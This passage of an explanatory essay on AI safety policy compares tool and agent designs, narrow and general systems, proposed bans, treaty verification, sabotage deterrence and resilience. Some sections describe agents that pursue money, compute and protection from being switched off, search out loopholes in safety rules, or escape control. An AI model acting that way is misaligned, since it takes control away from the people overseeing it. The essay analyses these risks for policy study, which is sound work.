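Good reasoning may also make up for missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can use facts from a passage in its prompt. A much better model might work out some of those facts from related subjects that the filter left in. We can't judge how likely this is from their experiment, because the models had no formal training to follow instructions and only 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the larger models fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents, which is a good sign for filtering. But those tests measured text prediction and question answering,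 whereas a frontier agent can spend hours on a problem.

### What happens when a predictor runs in a loop?

A predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can query it for what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that someone could do this to Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident. Developers already make agents out of language models in much the same way.

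The predictor would still have no goal of its own, because the goal would be in the program around it. This helps inspectors, because a goal written in a program is easier to read than one a model acquired in training. The program can also use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to cause harm, and stop if the estimate is too high.

Reading the goal does not reveal everything the agent might do to reach it. More money, computers and protection from being switched off would help with almost any long-term goal, so a successful plan may include getting them. Bengio and colleagues accept that this danger could return whenever someone asks the predictor for plans. They also warn that searching for plans that satisfy both a difficult goal and a safety rule may uncover loopholes in the rule.

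Anyone who has the weights can also skip the safety check. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot solve this problem, and they call for laws and treaties as well. Their design would give the most protection at a company that wants only a predictor. A company whose customers pay for agents would have a strong reason to add the loop that turns the predictor into an agent, and so would a military that wanted the system to act faster than its officers can.

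## Would narrow systems be good enough to replace general ones?

Narrow systems are good enough for some valuable jobs, such as forecasting the weather and predicting protein shapes. General systems are now better at programming, mathematics and most office work, and many of the specialised models that come close to them are general models with extra training. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would therefore be a serious setback for software companies but would hardly affect weather services.

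### Tools and agents

The debate began when Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute's researchers wanted to work out how to give a superhuman agent goals that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous result above 90 percent, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the design. He suggested building a "tool" instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one but does not drive the car.

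In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could usually separate the two steps and leave out the instruction to act. The tool could still have knowledge of every subject, because his proposal limits only a system's freedom to act.

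Karnofsky also answered some objections. Some people thought AGI would have to come from a self-improving program, and that such a program would be an agent. He replied that a programmer could run a tool through a fixed number of improvements and get a better tool. Others said that collecting data was already acting. He replied that the tool could recommend what to collect and leave the decision to people. A harder objection was that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky said such people would also ignore theories of safe agents, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a fair reply to the institute, but it means someone would have to enforce the use of tools.

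Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute the next month. He accepted that a system that only suggests plans might be the best design, but thought it would need much of the same safety work. One difficulty is explaining a plan to the user. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, nobody can check the claim by reading the sequence. If programmers reward the system for explanations that people accept, they may get persuasive explanations instead of true ones. Yudkowsky also doubted that most software gives advice. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, because asking would take too long.

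The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safe. Gwern's economic argument is that people want results more than advice, and that waiting for a person slows everything down. If a human takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, a faster program can never cut the total time by more than half. Human approval may also stop improving the result. In chess tournaments where people played with computers' help, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

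Waiting for humans already slows AI systems down. By Anthropic's figures, Claude's working sessions would take only a fifth as long if it never had to wait. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the spread of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to use them to remain.

Gwern also argues that systems learn better when they choose their own data and computation. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If the engineer tests temperatures at random, finding the answer to within a degree would take roughly 1,000 tests. If the engineer chooses each test after seeing the previous result, they can start at 500, halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten. For harder problems the difference can be even larger. A robot arm that moves at random may never pick anything up, so a recording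 of its movements would contain no successes to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing many games against itself.

But AlphaGo is also good evidence that narrow systems can compete. It chose its own moves in training but learned only Go. Gwern's learning argument shows that some freedom to act makes a system better, but that freedom can be limited to a game, a simulation or a closed laboratory. The argument gives no reason to think the system needs broad knowledge or internet access. The economic argument is harder to answer, because customers want things done in the outside world.

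Karnofsky and Gwern were both partly right about what came next. Language models got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text that they did not choose, which fits Karnofsky's expectations better than Gwern's. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make the models reason better, and turned them into agents. The simplest explanation, given in *Aren't AIs just tools?* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. *Tools want to become agents* points out that even a tool might recommend the change, because anyone who asks an AI for the best plan can also use the AI to carry it out, so the best plan may be to let it act.

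### A direct comparison in programming

Programming contests allow a fairly clean comparison between specialised and general systems, because a computer can score every answer. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its systems. o1 was a general reasoning model. OpenAI then made o1-ioi by giving o1 more training on programming and adding a procedure designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. A later model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and had no procedure designed for contests.

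o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, along with inputs to test them on. Software grouped the programs that produced identical outputs, ranked the groups with a scoring formula and submitted up to 50 programs, the same limit human contestants had. Engineers had tuned the formula on problems from earlier years.

OpenAI also tested the systems on past contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings.

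| System | Codeforces rating | Share of human competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored about 156, so the engineers' hand-designed procedure helped. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It needed only about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but reliable program and use it to check a faster one, which replaced part of the hand-designed procedure.

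Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, but within months a new general model, o3, beat the specialised version, o1-ioi, by 510 points. The comparison wasn't controlled, because o3 had far more training than o1-ioi, and a specialised version of o3 might have done better still. But it shows how quickly a specialised system can go out of date when general models are improving fast.

Specialised methods still help developers with weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking programs to bring an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, up to gold-medal level on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a newer system with its own collection of problems, synthetic examples and specialised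 training. But all these systems started as general language models, so their developers would have had nothing to specialise if a law had banned general models.

### Mathematics, medicine and finance

Mathematics has followed a similar course. In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six from the ordinary text, within the contest's limit of two sessions of four and a half hours each. Google DeepMind had given its model extra training on mathematical proofs, so specialisation had not disappeared. But by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored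 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent.

In medicine, specialised models offer lower costs more often than better answers. Google's MedGemma, from 2025, is a version of the general model Gemma 3 with extra medical training. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. That was within three points of DeepSeek's R1, and MedGemma costs roughly a tenth as much to run. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers might well prefer it. However, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2025) found that the general models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on 1,000 test items than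 two AI products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Such tests are only a rough guide to how well a system would help with real patients.

A small model can also come close to a much larger one in finance. Fin-R1, which researchers at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics released in 2025, has 7 billion parameters. It averaged 75 on a set of financial tests, while DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 78. But much of Fin-R1's training data was answers from R1.

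MedGemma and Fin-R1 show that a narrow product can be cheap and almost as good as a general one. But they are weak evidence that the world could do without general models, because MedGemma is a modified general model and Fin-R1 learned from one. A country could perhaps keep its existing general models and allow companies to make only specialised versions of them. The products would then improve more slowly, because companies would have no better general models to build on.

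### Where specialised systems still win

Developers trained AlphaFold and the best weather models from scratch on measurements of the physical world rather than adapting them from chatbots. General language models do not seriously compete with these specialized systems.

GenCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind described in December 2024, learned from about 40 years of past weather. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and number of days ahead. GenCast produces one 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single Google chip, which would cost about 50 cents at a rental price of $4 an hour. A full set of 50 forecasts, which shows how uncertain the weather is, would cost about $27. The European system runs its physical equations on a supercomputer for hours.

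AlphaFold 2 also takes little computing power to run. Once the software has found related sequences, it can predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute on one chip. Measuring a structure in a laboratory can take months.

These fields have a precise question, many measured answers and a clear way to score a prediction. A language model's knowledge of history and law does not help it calculate the air pressure over the Atlantic. Few jobs are like this, but some of the benefits people most want from AI, such as new drugs and materials, depend partly on such problems. Someone still has to decide which protein to study and what to do with the answer.

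### General agents that use narrow tools

A general agent can make some of those decisions. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson and colleagues (2025) gave several copies of GPT-4o different roles, such as immunologist and critic, and asked them to design small antibody fragments against new variants of the Covid-19 virus. The agents chose three specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and wrote the software to combine them. A human researcher gave occasional guidance. The team made 92 of the designs in a laboratory, and two of them bound better to recent variants.

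GPT-4o could not have predicted those protein structures by itself, so the result depended on narrow tools. But the result also weakens the case for relying only on narrow tools, because a general agent can use AlphaFold as easily as a biologist can. Every improvement in a narrow tool also helps the people who have a general agent to run it. Banning general systems would therefore mean losing whatever an agent with AlphaFold can do that a person with AlphaFold can't.

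The share of time an agent saves depends on the work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two years of design at a computer and eight of laboratory work and clinical trials. An agent that does the design ten times as fast cuts the total to 8.2 years, a saving of 18 percent. In a two-year software project with no physical work, the same increase in speed would save 90 percent. Gwern's argument against human approval also applies to slow physical steps, which limit how much agents can add.

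Narrow systems could provide a large share of AI's medical benefits, at least until agents and robots can speed up the laboratory work too. They could provide much less of the benefit in software, finance and AI research.

### Proposals to allow only limited systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to keep AI systems limited. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold has a great deal of intelligence but little autonomy or generality, and a self-driving car has autonomy without generality. Aguirre would place few restrictions on developing systems that are strong in one property, set stricter rules for those strong in two, and require advance approval for those strong in all three.

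He would also ban any model that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until countries agreed to raise the limits. The training limit is about 50 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The chips SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 could have reached that limit in about seven weeks if they ran at 40 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

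The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

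*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly. According to the summary Sanders and Casar gave before releasing the full text, the definition covers a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is close to many definitions of AGI, or one that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could include a general model behind a filter, and perhaps a predictor that becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop.

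The bill would also outlaw any system with one or more of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said current models can hack into computers and automate AI research. By their own account, the bill would ban models that people already use. The ban covers possession and internal use as well as sales, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping a model for its own staff.

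These traits do not separate narrow systems from general ones. A program that only finds and exploits software flaws would be illegal, and a drug-design program that can propose nerve agents might be too. A general model that was poor at research, hacking and the other listed abilities would be legal unless it met the definition of superintelligence. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but a company could not assume that its product was legal because it did only one job.

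Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. It would restrict most customers less, since they could keep using general models for other work. Lawmakers would still have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the full bill uses once and does not define, according to Reason. An agent that fixes a bug in an AI developer's training software helps build better AI, but so does an ordinary programming tool.

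### Who would gain by cheating?

A weather service that secretly used a general model would gain very little, while a drug company might gain some time. Companies that sell general models would be the most tempted, because AGI could replace workers one for one, which Aguirre considers their main reason for pursuing it. Workers earn roughly half of the world's income of about $100 trillion a year. A company that captured 1 percent of workers' earnings would take in $500 billion a year, almost five times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

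AI developers would have a further reason to cheat, since a general model could help them build its successor. They could use the forbidden model privately and sell only narrow products, so customers might never see it. Military leaders might cheat out of fear that another country would get an advantage they could not overcome.

Aguirre thinks these calculations are mistaken because nobody could control a superintelligence, so winning the race would not give the winner power. If leaders believed that, they would have much less reason to cheat. But they might still want a less capable general system that they expected to control. Many companies already have such systems and find them profitable.

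### How could a regulator tell?

An inspector could ask a supposedly narrow medical system to write software or plan a burglary. This test would catch a careless developer, but a general model with a good filter would refuse and look narrow. Even a model that seems unable to do these tasks may keep abilities that a little training brings back, as Lee and colleagues found with Korean-language ability.

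Counting compute is easier, but it measures a model's scale, not its breadth. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For Evo 2, a model trained on DNA by the Arc Institute and its partners, this gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, a general language model, it gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴. A limit just low enough to block Kimi K2 would only narrowly allow Evo 2, and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ would allow both.

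An inspector would learn more from a system's training records than from its filters. A model trained only on DNA cannot draft a contract, even if its owner changes the filters. A regulator could require developers to prove that they trained a system only on data for its task, and treat any system without that proof as general. The inspector would also have to check what the system connects to, because several narrow programs can act as an agent when other software links them.

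That rule would be fairly hard to evade, as long as the records were honest. It would allow AlphaFold and GenCast but ban MedGemma, Fin-R1 and nearly every product that can process ordinary language. A looser rule that accepted specialised versions of general models would allow those products, but their developers would still have general models they could use in private.

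## Which safety strategies suit which builders?

Safety work inside the leading companies does the most good if one of those companies is likely to build the first dangerous system. Laws, treaties and threats of sabotage can also restrain builders who are unwilling to cooperate, but only if someone can find them. If a builder is both hidden and uncooperative, the main options are safety methods that take so little money or effort that almost anyone would use them, and a society that can withstand attacks.

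### From three kinds of response to six strategies

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the safety proposals of their time into three groups. Societal measures, such as regulation, change how people develop and use AI. External constraints limit what a system can do, for instance by confining it to a sealed computer. Internal design aims to make a system safe through its goals. For the medium term, the proposals they favoured included regulation, confinement and "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. For the long term, they had more hope for systems that learn human values.

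Leading companies now combine internal design with constraints by training a model to behave well and then adding filters and permissions. Whether other builders will do the same is a harder question. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* therefore divides solutions into local ones, which make one AI system safe, and global ones, which deal with every AI system on Earth. By their definition, aligning one company's model is a local solution, however well it works.

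Both distinctions help sort today's strategies. Technical work includes methods that a careful company will pay for and methods cheap enough that even a careless one will use them. The societal measures are domestic laws, international agreements, threats of sabotage, and preparations to limit damage from misuse.

### What safety costs a developer

The cost of safety, often called the alignment tax, can be money, time or capability. A self-interested developer pays it when:

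cost of safety < (reduction in the chance of disaster × the developer's own loss) + other gains

A company also gains from safety by avoiding fines and attracting customers who prefer a reliable product. Suppose a company is worth $900 billion, about as much as Anthropic, and a testing programme would cut the chance of a disaster that ruins the company from 3 percent to 2 percent. That reduction is worth $9 billion to the owners, so they would pay $5 billion for the programme but not $20 billion. If the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the same reduction is worth $100 billion to the world. The company would therefore turn down many safety measures whose benefits to the world far exceed their price.

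Competition widens this gap, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. If a six-month delay would cost the company a tenth of its value by sending customers to rivals, the delay is worthwhile to the company only if it cuts the chance of ruin by more than ten percentage points. If the rivals had to stop for the same six months, the company would lose far fewer customers and might accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

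Engineers can make safety measures cheaper, courts can make a developer lose more if its AI causes a disaster, and a law or treaty can impose the same safety costs on rivals. The effect of courts is limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Developers also rely on their own estimates of the risk when deciding what to spend, so managers who think a disaster is impossible will spend nothing to prevent one.

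### Safety work inside the leading companies

Safety researchers at a frontier developer test its models, look for ways to make them more reliable, and try to persuade managers to act on the results. They can study unreleased models that outsiders never see. This strategy covers only a handful of builders and needs their consent. The work can succeed without outside access, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it has.

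The companies' written promises are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of precautions they would take. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, so their standards could all fall together.

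A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median score, so companies could improve without new discoveries. However, the scores measure what companies promise, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

Felstead suggests that companies could also cooperate on safety by reporting accidents, pooling compute for safety research, agreeing on when to pause and testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025. American competition law is an obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to pause could look like an agreement to restrict output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies, so Felstead wants the government to say clearly which kinds of cooperation are legal.

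Security is part of this strategy too, because a thief who copies a careful company's model weights can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists information security alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and successful, careful AI projects.

### The follower problem

Suppose the leading company reaches a dangerous level of ability and makes its system safe. A follower reaches the same level seven months later, and the leader's work on its own model does not make the follower's model safe. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a local solution that does not spread will not change the course of history.

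Z.ai's open-weight model, for example, took only five months to catch up with Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders some extra time to fix their software, but it did not stop others from developing the same ability.

Followers may also be less careful. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the Manhattan Project, whose scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, with later bomb programmes. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives meant for their country's first nuclear device. This is weak evidence, since the American army also exposed its own soldiers to nuclear tests in Nevada. A better reason to worry is that a follower trying to catch up has less time for precautions.

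A leader can use its head start to publish its safety methods, help defenders or persuade governments to act. It could also use its system to stop anyone else from building one, but Turchin and Denkenberger warn that this prospect gives people a motive to militarise AI. They thought Google might have a lead of one to two years in which to work on safety. Today's leaders have much shorter leads, unless automated research widens them again.

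### Methods cheap enough for reluctant developers

A safety method can spread even to careless developers if it costs them almost nothing. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, costs little. Some methods even improve the product. Developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback quickly because it made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved.

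Turchin and Denkenberger suggest distributing safety theory to all the main developers and selling safety tools as a service. Published methods could reach any number of builders, including unknown ones, because researchers at a secret military laboratory can read the same papers as everyone else. Builders who don't care about the rest of the world would still have a reason to use these methods, as long as they want their own system to work.

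This strategy therefore does more to prevent accidents than misuse. A general who orders a system for planning attacks wants it to obey him, so he has a reason to use an alignment method that is easy to adopt, but not a filter that blocks questions about weapons. Criminals who download an open-weight model likewise have a reason to remove its filters.

The most important problems also may not have cheap solutions. A popular safety method can hide faults, as when training on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. A safety method that makes AI more useful also brings in more money for building the next model.

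### Law in the developer's home country

A law can make an unwilling company pay for safety. One American law could cover the five developers with the most compute. Officials would need to know what goes on inside the companies, and the government would have to be willing to act.

Existing laws are modest. Stelling and colleagues describe two that rely on companies' own safety policies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a policy that meets certain standards. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a policy that also covers models they use internally. A company that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million, about what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every ten minutes in 2026. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague policies, which are harder to violate.

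Larger fines and government inspectors could fix much of this, but they would not change which models the law covers. European rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, but not to models those companies use only at home. The AI Act also exempts purely military systems, and a government is unlikely to prosecute its own secret project. A law that permitted only narrow systems would have the same gaps. If American rules delayed the leading companies by more than their lead over China, a Chinese developer could overtake them.

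### Agreement between states, and how to check it

An international agreement would impose the same limits on rivals in different countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would forbid superintelligence until developers could build it safely. MIRI concedes that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and that inspections could leak secrets, but considers a race more dangerous.

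The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

To trust such a deal, each country needs a way to verify that the other is keeping its promises. Chips are the most practical place to start, because few companies make them and frontier training needs so many. Each country could declare where its advanced chips are. Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite photographs, then check what the chips were doing.

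Inspectors also have to find a violation in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines "breakout time" as how long a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level. Under Aguirre's proposed limit of 10²⁷ operations per training run, a hidden site with 50,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, would need about 19 months to reach the limit. Inspectors who could find such a site within a year would be in time. But a year would be too long if a better training method gave the same result with a quarter of the compute, because the site would then need less than five months.

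Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its signatories to destroy warships. Barnett and Scher also consider deleting the most advanced models. Deletion would be much harder to verify, because a compressed copy of a model like Kimi K3 would fit on a portable disk.

In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspection faces a deeper obstacle, because civilian and military AI often work in the same way. Inspectors would have to look closely at both, which would expose each country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks.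 Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. The cartel would make honest builders easier to inspect, but a government that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark off its military systems.

An agreement can cover every company and public laboratory in the countries that sign it. It requires the consent of those governments but not of their companies. It works worst against small hidden projects and countries that don't sign.

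### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments could also deter a dangerous project by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. Each side would expect the other to sabotage any attempt, so neither would try.

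The threats would escalate in steps. A government might secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb a data centre, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down. This strategy does not require the builder's agreement, and it can be used against a company's data centre as well as a state laboratory's. But the attacker has to know where the project is and roughly how advanced it is.

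Hendrycks suggests a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI agents design the next generation of AI by themselves. He thinks producing superintelligence this way would take months, which would give rivals time to notice and act.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, rivals can see when someone crosses it, and both sides know where it is. Two concern the threat: the side making it must have the means and the will to carry it out. The last two are that the threatened penalty outweighs the gain from crossing the line and that the other side's leaders respond to penalties.

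The red line is the weakest part because AI is taking over research at companies like Anthropic gradually, so China would have trouble choosing when to attack. Each step looks too small to justify bombing a data centre, and by the time AI does all the research, it may be too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that governments would struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably.

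The attacks might not work either. MIRI notes that a developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. The Stuxnet worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's analyst observed, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim of sabotage can threaten retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

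Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no country has shut down the American power grid. The comparison is limited, because a national blackout is sudden and obvious, while research is automated gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that a state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

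They also argue that MAIM is useful even if it only delays a determined rival. That is reasonable, but MAIM would then be a way to gain time for other strategies, and much less like nuclear deterrence.

Critics also question whether the danger would justify an attack. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the rival could use decoys. If he is right, a country that loses the AI race can still defend itself. Karl Mueller notes in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war.

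MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better monitoring could support earlier red lines. With better monitoring and earlier red lines, MAIM would look a lot like an inspected agreement that countries enforce by sabotage. It would still not stop two countries from carelessly building misaligned systems for economic reasons, as Barnett and Scher point out.

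### Making society harder to harm

Governments and companies can prepare for AI-related disasters without knowing who will cause them. Hospitals can practise working without computers, software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures help even if the AI's builder is hidden or refuses to cooperate.

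Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson thinks countries should prepare out of self-interest. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI two years before another. Each gains $100 billion a year once it adopts, but the early adopter loses $30 billion a year to accidents and attacks, while the late adopter, which is better prepared, loses $10 billion. Nine years after the first country adopts, each has a net gain of $630 billion, and from then on the late adopter is ahead.

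Other researchers at RAND, the American think tank where Jackson works, apply the same idea to war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

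Resilience works best against harms that people can repair and learn from. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about biological weapons, which they think are much easier to use than to defend against. A superintelligence that escaped control could look for whatever the defenders had missed. A country may also need years to prepare by replacing old software or building vaccine factories, while followers catch up with the leader in months.

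### How much political will is there?

Barnett and Scher of MIRI compare four possible futures. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to control AI worldwide. In "Light-Touch", development stays mostly private, as it is today. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM. They rate the risks of each as follows.

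| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements of what would happen if governments managed to carry out each plan. The halt looks safest, but it needs the most cooperation. Anyone choosing what to work on has to multiply the halt's benefits by the chance that it happens.

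In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked plans by how much political will they require. Plan A needs enough will for a strong international agreement, which might allow about ten years of careful work. In Plan B, the US government makes extra lead time a national priority and gains one to three years. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use most of its few months' lead for safety work. In Plan D, even that company is mostly indifferent, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

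Verification matters most for Plan A. For Plan D, methods that need few resources matter most, because the employees cannot ask for much. For Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a self-described very rough draft of a proposed research programme for a responsible company. Employees can start on Plan D today, and their work can still be useful if a treaty comes later.

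### A worked ranking

Suppose a charity can fund either safety work inside the leading companies or cheap safety methods that any builder can use, but not both. It wants to prevent a disaster caused by the first dangerous system, where "dangerous" means powerful enough to cause a global disaster and unsafe enough to do it. The percentages below are assumptions.

| Source of the first dangerous system | Odds in case 1 | Odds in case 2 | Disasters prevented by work inside leaders | Disasters prevented by cheap methods |
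|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 70% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Follower company | 20% | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| State project | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

To score a strategy, multiply the odds of each source by the share of disasters prevented, then add the results.

Case 1, inside leaders: (0.7 × 40) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.1 × 5) = 29.5 percent

Case 1, cheap methods: (0.7 × 20) + (0.2 × 20) + (0.1 × 10) = 19 percent

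Case 2, inside leaders: (0.3 × 40) + (0.6 × 5) + (0.1 × 5) = 15.5 percent

Case 2, cheap methods: (0.3 × 20) + (0.6 × 20) + (0.1 × 10) = 19 percent

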